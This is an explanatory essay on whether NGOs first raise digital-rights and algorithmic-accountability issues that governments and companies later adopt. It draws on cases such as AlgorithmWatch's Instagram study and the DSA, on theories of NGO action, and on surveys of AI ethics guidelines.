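# How Digital Rights and Algorithmic Accountability Move from NGOs to Companies and Governments

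## What is claimed, and who counts as an NGO

Digital rights are human rights as they apply online, mainly free expression, privacy and equal treatment. Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build or use an automated system to explain it, answer for its effects and remedy any harm it causes. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are non-profit groups independent of governments and companies. They have worked on digital rights since at least 1990, and some have specialised in automated decisions since the mid-2010s. In a popular account of the field, an NGO first spots a problem, such as a biased algorithm or the unfair removal of posts, and companies and governments then take it up.

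Researchers' access to platform data fits that account well. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, an NGO with offices in Berlin and Zürich, began to study how Instagram ranks pictures. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that shared their newsfeeds with the project. In May 2021 Facebook, Instagram's owner, objected that this breached its terms of service and hinted at legal action. AlgorithmWatch closed the project in July. In August it went public and urged EU lawmakers to guarantee data access in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, then still a draft. The DSA came into force in November 2022 and included a data-access duty. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services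 Act*.

By contrast, the campaign against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, has not yet led to binding international rules. Seven NGOs agreed to form a joint campaign in October 2012, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning*. The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page, and the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supportive governments in November 2026. The UN-backed talks in Geneva still ended that month with a plan to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those talks run by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, whereas the EU could pass the DSA by majority vote.

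### The terms

People often use "NGO" and "civil society" interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement about who came first. Civil society is the broader category. Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), a report from a French think tank, includes NGOs, advocacy groups, social movements, trade unions and individuals, and deliberately extends the term to academia and whistleblowers. Siapera and Farries (2025), in *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, add professional associations and community networks, and caution against assuming that such a mixed group speaks for the public. Within civil society, they distinguish digital rights organisations, which defend the human rights that communications technology affects. Typical concerns are internet shutdowns, encryption, facial recognition and the systems that recommend content.

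In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), Johnson argues that algorithmic accountability is more than openness about how an algorithm works, which is what many people use the term to mean. Johnson starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency provides at most the information the forum needs. Trade secrecy limits what the actor discloses, the actor chooses what to leave out, and somebody has to be able to understand the rest.

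The Instagram dispute illustrates the difference. AlgorithmWatch found evidence that Instagram probably encouraged creators to post pictures that showed their bodies in certain ways. Facebook replied that the research was flawed but did not list the flaws, and it had no obligation to answer AlgorithmWatch further. Under Bovens's definition, Facebook was an actor, but no forum had power over it. The DSA created such a forum by letting the Commission demand answers and impose fines.

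Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, rank or keep what users post. In May 2021, Colombian users noticed that their posts about protests were disappearing, and Palestinian users made similar complaints. Instagram said within days that it had fixed the "issue" and had never meant to silence protesters. Other users have complained of "shadowbans", where a platform leaves a post up but does not show it to others.

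Soft law is the family of principles, codes and pledges that no court enforces, as against binding or "hard" law. Renaissance Numérique places AI initiatives on a line from dialogue through soft law to domestic regulation. The experts it convened also judged that civil society has the most room at the start of a decision, when parties are still setting the agenda, and again at the review stage, but little when an institution formally adopts the text. If that is right, NGOs will tend to be visible early whether or not they shape the result. (Theories of how issues spread, which the next section takes up, offer several reasons for this.)

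### Six organisations and what they were for

The main bodies in this field began with quite different jobs:

- 1990, Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), United States. The software developer Mitch Kapor and the lyricist John Perry Barlow announced it on 10 July, four months after the Secret Service had seized computers from a games publisher in Texas. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society* quotes its purpose as "education, lobbying, and litigation" on digital speech and on extending the US Constitution into cyberspace. EFF itself dates its first email to supporters to 21 July, eleven days after the launch, which agrees.
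- 2002, European Digital Rights (EDRi). Ten privacy and civil liberties organisations from seven EU countries founded it in Berlin on 8 June 2002 to defend civil rights in the digital age, according to the press release that European Digital Rights (2002) sent out five days later.
- 2009, Access Now. Four people started it after Iran's disputed presidential election, to help protesters communicate securely, keep independent websites running and get video out of the country. EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* names the founders, and EFF (2026) gives the same year.
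- 2016, AlgorithmWatch, Germany. AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May, with a manifesto on automated decision-making.
- 2016, Algorithmic Justice League, United States. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), launched it after facial analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. It combines research and art to raise awareness of harms from AI.
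- 2017, AI Now Institute, United States. New York University (NYU) celebrated its opening on 15 November as a research centre on the social implications of AI, as NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reports.

Only EDRi's founding date is in doubt. On its twentieth anniversary, EDRi wrote that it was "formally established" in June 2003. That account lists the same ten founders from the same seven countries, so the later date probably marks a legal formality, and 2002 is the better date for the network's start.

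Each of these subjects is older than the date given for it. Non-profit computing groups existed at least a decade before EFF, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had a project on digital technology in the late 1980s. Saying that NGOs raised an issue can also conceal a dispute among them over the remedy. In the early 1990s the ACLU and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed federal plans for wiretapping digital telephone systems, while EFF negotiated to make the bill less bad. A writer in *Wired* accused EFF of helping the bill pass. EFF then left Washington, and its policy director stayed behind to found the Center for Democracy & Technology.

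### Three questions inside one claim

The popular claim combines three questions: who raised the issue first, whether NGO pressure caused the change, and whether the change worked and lasted. An NGO can raise an issue first without causing the change that follows, and it can cause a change that fails or is later reversed.

In Illinois, an NGO was involved early but did not clearly cause the law that followed. In 2008 the state passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which stops private companies from collecting fingerprints and similar data without written notice and consent. ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* says the organisation led the initiative. The legislative record suggests another cause. The findings in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* bill point to companies that were using Chicago as a test site for biometric payments,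 and name "Pay By Touch", a system that let shoppers pay by fingerprint. Pay By Touch had just gone bankrupt, and the bill's House sponsor cited the bankruptcy when introducing it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric*. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously and without floor debate. The bankruptcy of a company that held customers' fingerprints was reason enough for legislators to act, and it is hard to say how far they would have gone without the ACLU. Most likely, the bankruptcy prompted the bill and the ACLU organised the effort to pass it.

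The order of events alone is even weaker evidence of influence. As an example of effective advocacy, Renaissance Numérique cites an investigation of TikTok's effects on teenagers, which AI Forensics and Amnesty International published in November 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. The three-month gap is suggestive, but the Commission may already have been considering action against TikTok.

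An NGO may also be the reason a government acted on an issue that somebody else raised, because it had the lawyers and the patience to keep pressing for a decade.

Even when NGOs do cause a change, it may not work. *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a 2025 keynote by Matthias Spielkamp, a founder of AlgorithmWatch. He said that EU leaders had adopted many of the group's proposals for the DSA, and that an open letter with more than 6,000 signatures had also influenced the law. Spielkamp was describing his own organisation's influence, so he is not a neutral source, though AlgorithmWatch's request to the Commission in September 2020 does predate the law. He also said that AlgorithmWatch faced considerable bureaucratic hurdles when it tried to use the new access rules. The X decision, the first of its kind according to *EU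 Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), came three years after the law entered into force.

Successes may not last. In an otherwise celebratory anniversary account, EDRi concedes that member states are now undermining some of its earlier wins, on airline passenger records and communications data retention, by working around court rulings or passing new restrictive laws.

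### Where researchers, journalists and whistleblowers belong

Who first raised an issue can depend on how we categorise the people involved. Renaissance Numérique makes the popular claim in nearly its pure form, writing that civil society organisations "play a key role in bringing to light emerging issues" with AI. Its examples link to an Amnesty International report, an MIT Media Lab study of biased facial analysis, and a news story about documents from a lawsuit over teenagers' safety on TikTok. Only Amnesty is an NGO in the ordinary sense. The MIT study supports the claim if civil society includes academia, as Renaissance Numérique has it, but counts against it if universities are excluded.

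Roboticists, ethicists, philosophers and lawyers raised the issue of autonomous weapons before 2012, although it can look like one that NGOs started that year. In 2009 several of them set up their own NGO, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which became one of the campaign's seven founders. Johnson's footnotes cite an earlier article, "Killer Robots", which the philosopher Rob Sparrow published in an academic journal in 2007. On a strict reading, then, academics raised the issue first and NGOs organised around it.

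AlgorithmWatch has similar origins. Spielkamp credits a report on "algorithmic accountability reporting" by Nick Diakopoulos, an academic who writes about journalism, as the inspiration. Its founders included a data journalist and the publisher of an online magazine. During the 2021 dispute with Facebook, an NGO, a university team and a newsroom all argued the same point. Facebook had shut down the accounts of researchers at NYU's Ad Observatory, who collected political advertisements through a browser add-on, and The Markup (2021), a non-profit newsroom with its own monitoring project, protested publicly. Taken literally, the usual definition of an NGO would include The Markup and arguably NYU, which is a private non-profit university, but exclude a state university doing the same work.

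Two of the six organisations listed above are just as hard to classify. MIT's Media Lab lists the Algorithmic Justice League among its own projects, on a page by Buolamwini titled *Algorithmic Justice League*. The League is also "fiscally sponsored" by another non-profit, Code for Science & Society, which provides its legal and financial home. When AI Now opened as a university centre, its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, held posts at Microsoft and Google. Credit for the issues AI Now raised could go to a university, to civil society or to two company insiders.

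Coverage of AI Now's launch also overstated how new its field was. Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, wrote that there was almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society. But Johnson cites a 2015 journal article by Diakopoulos on algorithmic accountability and a 2016 article by Megan Garcia on algorithmic bias, "Racist in the Machine". Claims to have been first often come from launch publicity and need checking against the earlier literature.

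Whistleblowers are the hardest to classify. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, was a contractor working for that agency. He belongs to civil society if people are classified by what they did, but his disclosure came from inside the state if they are classified by who they worked for. NGOs clearly took up the issue afterwards, in campaigns and in court.

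### Why a list of victories proves little

Most accounts of NGO influence begin with a success and work backwards. EDRi, for example, has published a list of its network's victories, including a ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a surveillance law that a member organisation had challenged. The cases are real, but a list of wins alone cannot show what caused them, because the factors they share may also be present in campaigns that failed. Researchers call studying only the cases where a result occurred "selection on the outcome".

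Suppose there are 50 digital issues, and NGOs campaign early on 40 of them. Governments legislate on eight of those 40 and on two of the ten that NGOs ignored. Someone who studies only the ten resulting laws will find that an early NGO campaign preceded eight of them, and may conclude that campaigning works. But governments legislated on one in five issues both with and without a campaign, so the campaigns made no visible difference. If governments had legislated on none of the ten neglected issues, the same eight laws would be evidence that campaigning helps. Judging the effect of campaigns therefore requires a comparison with the issues NGOs ignored, which an author who collects only victories leaves out.

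Autonomous weapons belong in such a comparison because early organisation, hundreds of member groups and the support of 98 states have not been enough to produce a treaty. This case alone cannot establish that campaigning is useless, because that would require a comparison with issues nobody campaigned on, and these leave few records. Some failures also go unreported. AlgorithmWatch disclosed Facebook's threat only after the NYU researchers had lost their accounts, and suspected that there were other cases nobody had heard of. The groups of issues being compared also have to be alike in other ways, but NGOs choose issues where they see a chance of winning and where a funder will pay.

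Without a good comparison, a researcher can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim within a single case by looking for the documents and events that each explanation predicts. For the Illinois law, if the ACLU was decisive, its wording should appear in early drafts and its staff in the sponsors' correspondence. If the bankruptcy was decisive, legislators should have shown little interest before it. The sponsor's introduction suggests that the bankruptcy was the trigger, but it doesn't show who wrote the consent rules, which the drafting files might reveal.

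## Theories of why NGOs act first and how issues spread

Process tracing needs precise explanations to test. Economists offer several reasons why an NGO might act on a problem before anyone else does, and political scientists have described how the problem then reaches governments and companies. Most of this work predates the disputes over algorithms and deals with lighthouses, trade unions, women's suffrage and land mines.

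### Why a non-profit might move first

*Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (Weisbrod, 1972) analyses how voting affects the supply of collective goods, which benefit many people at once, such as clean air or a fire brigade. Under majority rule, a government supplies roughly what the median voter wants, meaning the middle voter when all are ranked by how much they would want at the going tax price. In the paper's example of seven voters, the fourth gets the preferred amount, the first three pay for more than they want, and the last three would pay for more than they get. Those last three can move elsewhere, form a local government, buy a private substitute (such as a ship's radar instead of a lighthouse) or finance a voluntary organisation to supply the rest.

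Weisbrod's theory predicts that voluntary organisations will supply a new good before government does. People do not all begin to want the good at the same time, so at first the median voter wants none of it and the government supplies none. The minority that already wants it turns to voluntary organisations. Weisbrod's historical example was sixteenth-century England, where the state supplied few civilian services and private philanthropies paid for schools, hospitals, fire-fighting equipment and the care of prisoners. He offered this single case only as fragmentary evidence. He also expected more voluntary provision in more diverse populations, because more of their voters have preferences far from the median.

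An audit of a ranking algorithm is a collective good in this sense, since anybody can use the published findings. Few voters would have paid taxes for one in 2015. Weisbrod's model therefore produces the popular pattern, in which the NGO acts first and the government acts once the median voter wants audits too, even if the NGO influenced nobody. The model explains who supplies a service, so it fits an NGO that runs audits better than one that spends its money lobbying for a law.

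Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, proposed a different reason in 1980. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, calls his "contract failure" the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist. The theory concerns cases where buyers cannot judge what they have paid for. A donor to famine relief, for example, does not see whether the food arrives. A commercial firm could deliver less and keep the difference. A non-profit is not allowed to pay its surplus to the people who run it, so they gain less by cheating. Algorithm audits fit this description because few readers can repeat the test, so most have to trust whoever ran it.

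Contract failure would explain why NGOs rather than consultancies produce audits, but not who acts first. Its premise that non-profits are more trustworthy is also disputed. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that they are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the method of comparing what non-profit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. An NGO also has a reason to exaggerate, since an alarming finding may bring in more donations than a dull one.

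### Why most of the people affected stay silent

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives reasons to expect that NGOs would not lead. The economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will usually not organise to pursue it if there are many of them. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and every member enjoys the result whether or not they helped. Rational, self-interested members therefore leave the work to others, even when all of them agree on the goal. Large groups do organise if they can compel members to pay or offer something that only contributors receive. Small groups organise more easily.

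Olson ended with the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence, such as migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers. People whom an algorithm has overcharged or wrongly rejected are in a similar position, and many of them also do not know it has happened. By Olson's logic, we would expect platforms to be well organised, because they are few and each has a lot at stake, and their users to be poorly organised.

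Suppose an online shop's pricing system wrongly charges a million customers 5 euros each, or 5 million euros in total. If complaining takes time and paperwork worth 30 euros, a customer who complains and wins is still 25 euros worse off than one who does nothing, so nobody complains. The customers could commission an audit for 80,000 euros, or 8 cents each, but each of them does better if the others pay, and collecting a million payments of 8 cents would probably cost more than the audit. The shop, meanwhile, has 5 million euros to protect and can act alone.

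If a foundation gives an NGO the 80,000 euros, one audit covers every customer, because the same fault caused every overcharge. If the audit has a one in ten chance of winning full refunds, its expected value is 500,000 euros, more than six times its cost, and a 1.6% chance would be enough to break even. The customers still do nothing themselves, but the foundation has paid for an audit that was worth its cost to them as a group, though not to any one of them.

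Regulators with inspection budgets could run the same audits that foundations pay NGOs to run, and so could law firms that pool small claims in return for a share of the winnings. NGOs are therefore likely to lead where regulators are slow or lack powers and where courts do not allow pooled claims, and to matter less elsewhere.

Olson himself thought his theory was of little use for studying charities. If donors are said to give in exchange for a feeling of moral worth, any gift counts as rational and no evidence could refute the theory. He also conceded that voting and signing petitions take so little time and effort that people disregard the burden and do them anyway. The 6,000 signatures on AlgorithmWatch's open letter about the DSA are therefore consistent with his theory, but they do not show how many signatories would have paid for the campaign.

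### Patrons and founders

*The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) provided the best-known evidence that outside money solves Olson's problem. Walker sent questionnaires to 913 American membership groups concerned with national policy and got usable replies from 564. Nearly four in five had formed around an occupation or industry, much as Olson would expect, and only 117 were open to any citizen. Walker concluded that whether groups form and survive depends even more on money from outside the membership than on attracting members. *Resources and Agendas*, a later article that builds on this work, adds that citizens' groups rely disproportionately on individual donors and foundations.

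Walker drew the survey's sample from a directory of groups that existed around 1980, so it omits groups that looked for a patron and never found one. He also excluded university research centres and public-interest law firms, both of which are common in digital rights.

Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, surveyed founders instead and rejected any strong version of Walker's argument. Patrons had prompted many public interest groups, but most existed because an independent founder decided to start one, often in response to a particular event. Olson's problem hardly arose at that point, because the founder and a few friends did the work. *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), which draws on a survey of 60 founders, attributes the growth in such groups to factors including low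 start-up costs, more active patrons and rapid social change.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because starting a group and keeping it going are different problems. Four people could found Access Now in the weeks after a disputed election without solving the problems Olson described, but paying staff for the next fifteen years is a different task. Encyclopedias of sociology record a similar split over social movements. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* describes one school that stresses money and leadership from outside sponsors and another that stresses resources from the grassroots.

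If patrons matter this much, they also choose which problems become visible. A foundation that can afford ten audits and hears of forty suspicious systems will leave thirty unaudited. The people harmed by those thirty systems will keep ignoring their 5-euro losses, which is one reason neglected issues leave so few records.

### From a few campaigners to a common norm

The norm life cycle is the standard account of how a new idea of proper conduct spreads between governments. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. They look for evidence of norms in the justifications people give. They point out that the United States would have had no reason to explain its continued use of land mines in South Korea if it had not recognised an emerging norm against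 them. Instagram's 2021 statement that it had never meant to silence protesters similarly suggests that the company recognised a norm against doing so, but does not show whether it followed that norm.

The cycle has three stages:

1. Emergence. Norm entrepreneurs, meaning people or groups who promote a new standard, try to persuade a first set of states. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and then helped to found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Much of the work is finding the right name for a problem. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called it "female circumcision". Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, either one they build themselves or an existing body such as the World Bank, whose staff and other aims then colour the message.
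2. Cascade. Once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, and often without any campaign at home. Their leaders want to look legitimate to their own citizens, to conform with their peers and to think well of themselves. Governments, NGOs and international organisations encourage them with praise, criticism and monitoring, backed in some cases by sanctions.
3. Internalisation. People stop arguing about the norm and follow it by habit. Professional training does much of this work, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first.

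Finnemore and Sikkink say the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 to 1930, to reach 20 countries, then about a third of the total. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. With land mines, 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December.

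Studies of whether NGOs cause laws could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same norm and both be right. A study of early adopters would find domestic campaigns indispensable, while a study of late adopters would find them irrelevant. A late adopter may have an active domestic NGO that had little to do with the outcome.

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. On autonomous weapons, 98 states, about half the members of the United Nations, support a binding instrument, but there is still no treaty. This does not refute the theory, because the threshold of a third of states is only a minimum. Finnemore and Sikkink say that some "critical" states must also join, meaning those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For weapons these would be the states that build them. But critical states are much easier to identify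 after a campaign has succeeded or failed than before, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that the norms that spread best are those against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short, and those in favour of legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which involved many of the same people, did not. For algorithms, it implies that a hiring tool that rejects women should cause trouble for its makers sooner than a ranking system whose harm builds up over years. On this view, a ban on autonomous weapons should also spread very easily, but so far it has not. Other scholars doubt that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds at all. Richard Price, for example, argues that chemical weapons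 are no more terrible than many weapons that remain legal.

The norm life cycle is a theory about states, and it applies poorly to companies. In the theory, a norm spreads quickly by imitation once about a third of states have adopted it. There are nearly two hundred states to imitate each other, but a third of the largest social media platforms is only two or three firms.

### Going round an obstacle

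*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "boomerang" pattern that begins when a government refuses to deal with a domestic group. The group sends its information to allies abroad, who take it to their own governments or to an international organisation. Those governments or organisations then put pressure on the first government, perhaps by threatening its aid or trade, or by embarrassing it. The boomerang works only if the allies have leverage and the target cares about what it could lose. AlgorithmWatch's appeal to EU lawmakers after Facebook's threat followed a similar path, with a company in place of the hostile government.

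Boomerang campaigns tend to obscure who raised an issue first. The foreign ally usually has the press office and the English-language report, so people can easily credit it with an issue that a local group raised. The issue can also change as it spreads. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN meeting in 2003 and 2005, organisations from the global North concentrated on identity and recognition, while those from the South cared more about resources and economic inequality, according to research that Siapera and Farries review.

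The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he divided American policy-making into three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice something wrong through statistics, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the public mood. Now and then a "policy window" opens briefly, and a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem.

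The Illinois biometric law fits this pattern closely. A bankruptcy created the problem, someone had consent rules ready, and no party had a reason to object. This is only modest evidence for the theory, though, because observers mostly identify a window by the fact that a law passed. Kingdon thought it largely futile to search for an idea's originator, because every idea has an earlier source. On his account, an NGO's advantage is having a workable proposal ready when the window opens, even if someone else noticed the problem first.

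NGOs can also press companies directly, without involving governments. The economist David Baron used the term "private politics" for conflicts that the parties settle without recourse to law or government. An activist group makes a demand of a company, threatens a boycott or bad publicity if the company refuses, and may offer public praise if it agrees. Finnemore and Sikkink mention this route only in a footnote, citing the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes.

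Refunds would cost the online shop 5 million euros. Suppose an NGO threatens a campaign that would cost the shop 20 million euros in lost sales if it caught on. If the shop thinks the campaign has a one in ten chance of catching on, its expected loss is 2 million euros and it ignores the threat. At one in three, the expected loss is 6.7 million euros, and refunding customers is cheaper. Companies with famous brands and customers who easily switch should therefore give way first. A firm that sells risk-scoring software to police forces has no shoppers to lose, so campaigners would have to pressure its government clients instead. A company may also withdraw a concession once public attention moves on, because it no longer has a reason to keep it and no law requires it to.

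### NGOs inside the rule-making

Other researchers see NGOs as part of the regulatory process, with a role that continues long after an issue reaches the agenda. Regulation usually involves a rule-maker and a target, and often an intermediary, such as an auditor. Monciardini and Conaldi, in *The European regulation of corporate social responsibility*, extend this model to organizations that act for the people a rule is meant to protect. Trade unions do so formally, while NGOs mostly appoint themselves and have a weaker link to the people they speak for.

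Monciardini and Conaldi's argument is most relevant to rules that require companies to disclose information. These rules work only if somebody reads the disclosures and then complains, sues, sells shares or runs a campaign. Otherwise, the company gets credit for openness without changing its conduct. Likewise, the DSA's data-access duty would achieve little if no researcher had the staff to apply for the data.

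Their evidence comes from EU rules on companies' social and environmental reporting between 2000 and 2017, and includes 42 interviews. They conclude that NGOs had a key role in reshaping these rules when their interests converged with those of investors and unions. This gives some support for NGO influence, and the added weight plausibly came from investors, who can sell their shares. But the study centres on two umbrella organisations that an earlier project had identified as central to the reforms, so it selects on the outcome.

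De Souza and Taylor argue in *Rebooting the global consensus* (2025) that NGOs may also write their own norms for data and AI without waiting for states to adopt them. The norm they identify is "nothing about us without us", a phrase from the disability rights movement. Under it, the people a dataset represents would have the right to grant or refuse permission for its use, through democratic bodies that speak for them. De Souza and Taylor contrast this with the prevailing treatment of data as a commodity, and judge civil society's norm-making comparable in scale and scope to that of states. But the scale of that effort is weak evidence that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as something a community shares, so stronger evidence would be data holders who feel obliged to explain why they did not ask permission.

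Siapera and Farries are much less hopeful. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw civil society as part of how modern liberal states govern. To get a problem dealt with, an NGO has to describe it in terms that officials and companies already use, and the NGO's participation makes their decisions look democratic. This can happen even to groups that oppose the system outright. If they are right, a long record of consultations with NGOs is poor evidence of influence. At the UN summit, negotiators often relegated civil society's contributions to annexes. The argument is hard to test, because a sceptic can read an NGO's victory as co-optation and its defeat as exclusion. Testing it requires saying in advance what kind of victory would count against it, such as a rule that costs platforms much of their advertising income.

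The theories predict different records, and for most of them it is possible to say what evidence would be damaging.

| Theory | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand | NGOs supply audits and advice before governments do, and more so in diverse populations | Public agencies usually supply them first, or diversity makes no difference |
| Contract failure | NGO audits are more reliable than commercial ones, and readers trust them more | NGO audits contain as many errors or slanted findings |
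| Collective action | Large groups with small individual losses stay unorganised, while companies lobby | Such groups regularly organise and pay their own way |
| Patronage | Campaigns appear where a funder is interested and fade when grants end | Campaigns are as common and as durable without outside money |
| Independent founders | Groups start soon after a particular event, before any large grant | Most groups start at a funder's suggestion |
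| Norm life cycle | Early adopters face strong campaigns at home; after roughly a third have adopted, others follow without them | Late adopters still act only under pressure at home, or adoption never speeds up |
| Boomerang | A local complaint comes first, then foreign allies, then a change by the target | The target changes before any outside pressure, or the foreign group raised the issue itself |
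| Three streams | Laws follow a scandal or a change of government and reuse older proposals | Laws pass at quiet times, or officials draft them from scratch after the event |
| Private politics | Well-known consumer brands change first, with no law in prospect | Firms with no public profile change just as fast, or firms move only when a law is coming |
| Regulatory intermediaries | Disclosure rules change conduct where organised groups use the information | Conduct changes equally where nobody is watching |
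| Norm-building by civil society | Data holders seek communities' permission, or excuse themselves for not doing so, before any law requires it | Only NGOs use the language of the norm |
| Legitimation | Institutions consult NGOs widely but adopt only proposals that leave business models alone | NGOs win rules that cut deeply into platforms' main income |

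## What collections of published principles show about who spoke first

Several of these theories make predictions about timing, and published statements of principle are one place to check them, because most carry an author and a date. Companies, governments and NGOs issued more than a hundred such statements on AI between 2016 and mid-2019, and activists have been writing charters of internet rights since the 1990s. Researchers have collected both kinds and coded them by subject. Their collections are good evidence of what each sector cared about, but they only weakly indicate who cared first.

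### Statements on AI ethics

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. It scored each one on 25 topics, such as privacy, misinformation and unemployment. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned only in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the text gave at least two of the following: a definition, a reason the topic matters, and a recommendation. Length did not count, so one clear sentence in a single-page code could earn a 2. Two people coded every document separately and then settled their differences.

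The researchers used the scores to calculate breadth, the number of topics a document covers at all, and depth, its average score over all 25 topics. A document with ten substantive topics and five minor ones has a breadth of 15 and a depth of 1.0, which is close to the average for the whole collection. They also rated how openly each organisation had drafted its text, from a closed committee to public consultation, and whether the text discussed how a particular law applied to AI. Schiff and colleagues found large differences between sectors:

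| | Governments and intergovernmental bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Depth, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Drafted with some outside participation | About three quarters | Similar to governments | About a quarter |
| Discussed a specific law in detail | More than half | One in three | One in five |

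Document length probably explains some of the gap between companies and the other two sectors, since the average company document was about a third as long as the others. Companies covered fewer topics, but they covered those in similar depth. When Schiff and colleagues left out the topics a document never mentioned, depth was about 1.5 to 1.6 in all three sectors. The participation ratings are rough because they rely on the information each document gives about its own drafting.

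Companies, NGOs and governments all gave most attention to the same five topics: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. But companies stressed problems that engineers might hope to fix, such as bias and lack of transparency, while NGOs covered a wider range, including accountability, misinformation and the hostile use of AI. Governments wrote much more than the others about unemployment and economic growth.

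These priorities fit the idea of NGOs as watchdogs, but they don't show that NGOs raised the issues first. Governments covered slightly more topics than NGOs, which weakens any claim that NGOs alone noticed what governments missed. Companies may have emphasized bias because campaigners had already persuaded them, or because it was the complaint they found easiest to answer. Schiff and colleagues compared the sectors over the whole period, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

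Their NGO category is also much broader than the usual meaning of the word. It includes professional associations, research groups, academic conferences and even state universities, on the grounds that their documents resembled those of NGOs more than those of governments or companies. If a university department was the first to write about a problem, it would be counted as an NGO.

A larger review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), analysed 200 guidelines from 37 countries. Governments and companies together wrote 48% of them, civil society organisations and NGOs 17%, other non-profits 16% and academic institutions 12.5%. The NGO share is therefore 17% on the narrowest definition, and about 45% if the category is as broad as that of Schiff and colleagues and includes other non-profits and academic institutions.

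In this review, governments most often called for transparency (89.5% of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5%) and NGOs for fairness (88.2%). The most cited principles were fairness, reliability and dignity in 2014, accountability in 2017 and transparency in 2018. These results do not show that NGOs put fairness on the agenda and others followed, because the review does not break down the yearly rankings by type of author. The 2014 ranking also probably rests on a handful of texts, since 64.5% of the documents date from 2017 to 2019.

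The bunching of dates also suggests a common cause. Corrêa and colleagues link the boom to events that everybody in the field heard about. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of personal data in political advertising, and the first death caused by a self-driving car followed in 2018. A company and an NGO that both published a principle on fairness a few months after the COMPAS story may have been responding to the story rather than to each other.

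Similar wording can also hide different commitments. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency, only one of which includes audits. An organisation that promises transparency in the weaker sense has not agreed to let outsiders inspect its systems, as an NGO might demand. Corrêa and colleagues also cite a smaller review in which 88% of company documents referred to human rights, compared with 46% of government documents. That review had only eight company documents, and a company can mention human rights while committing itself to almost nothing. Of the 200 guidelines in their own review, only 4.5% proposed any binding rule.

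### Charters on what people may post

NGOs have also written "digital bills of rights", which declare the rights people should have online. Most of these declarations have no legal force. Some scholars call the wider effort "digital constitutionalism", because it borrows from constitutions the idea of listing rights and limiting power.

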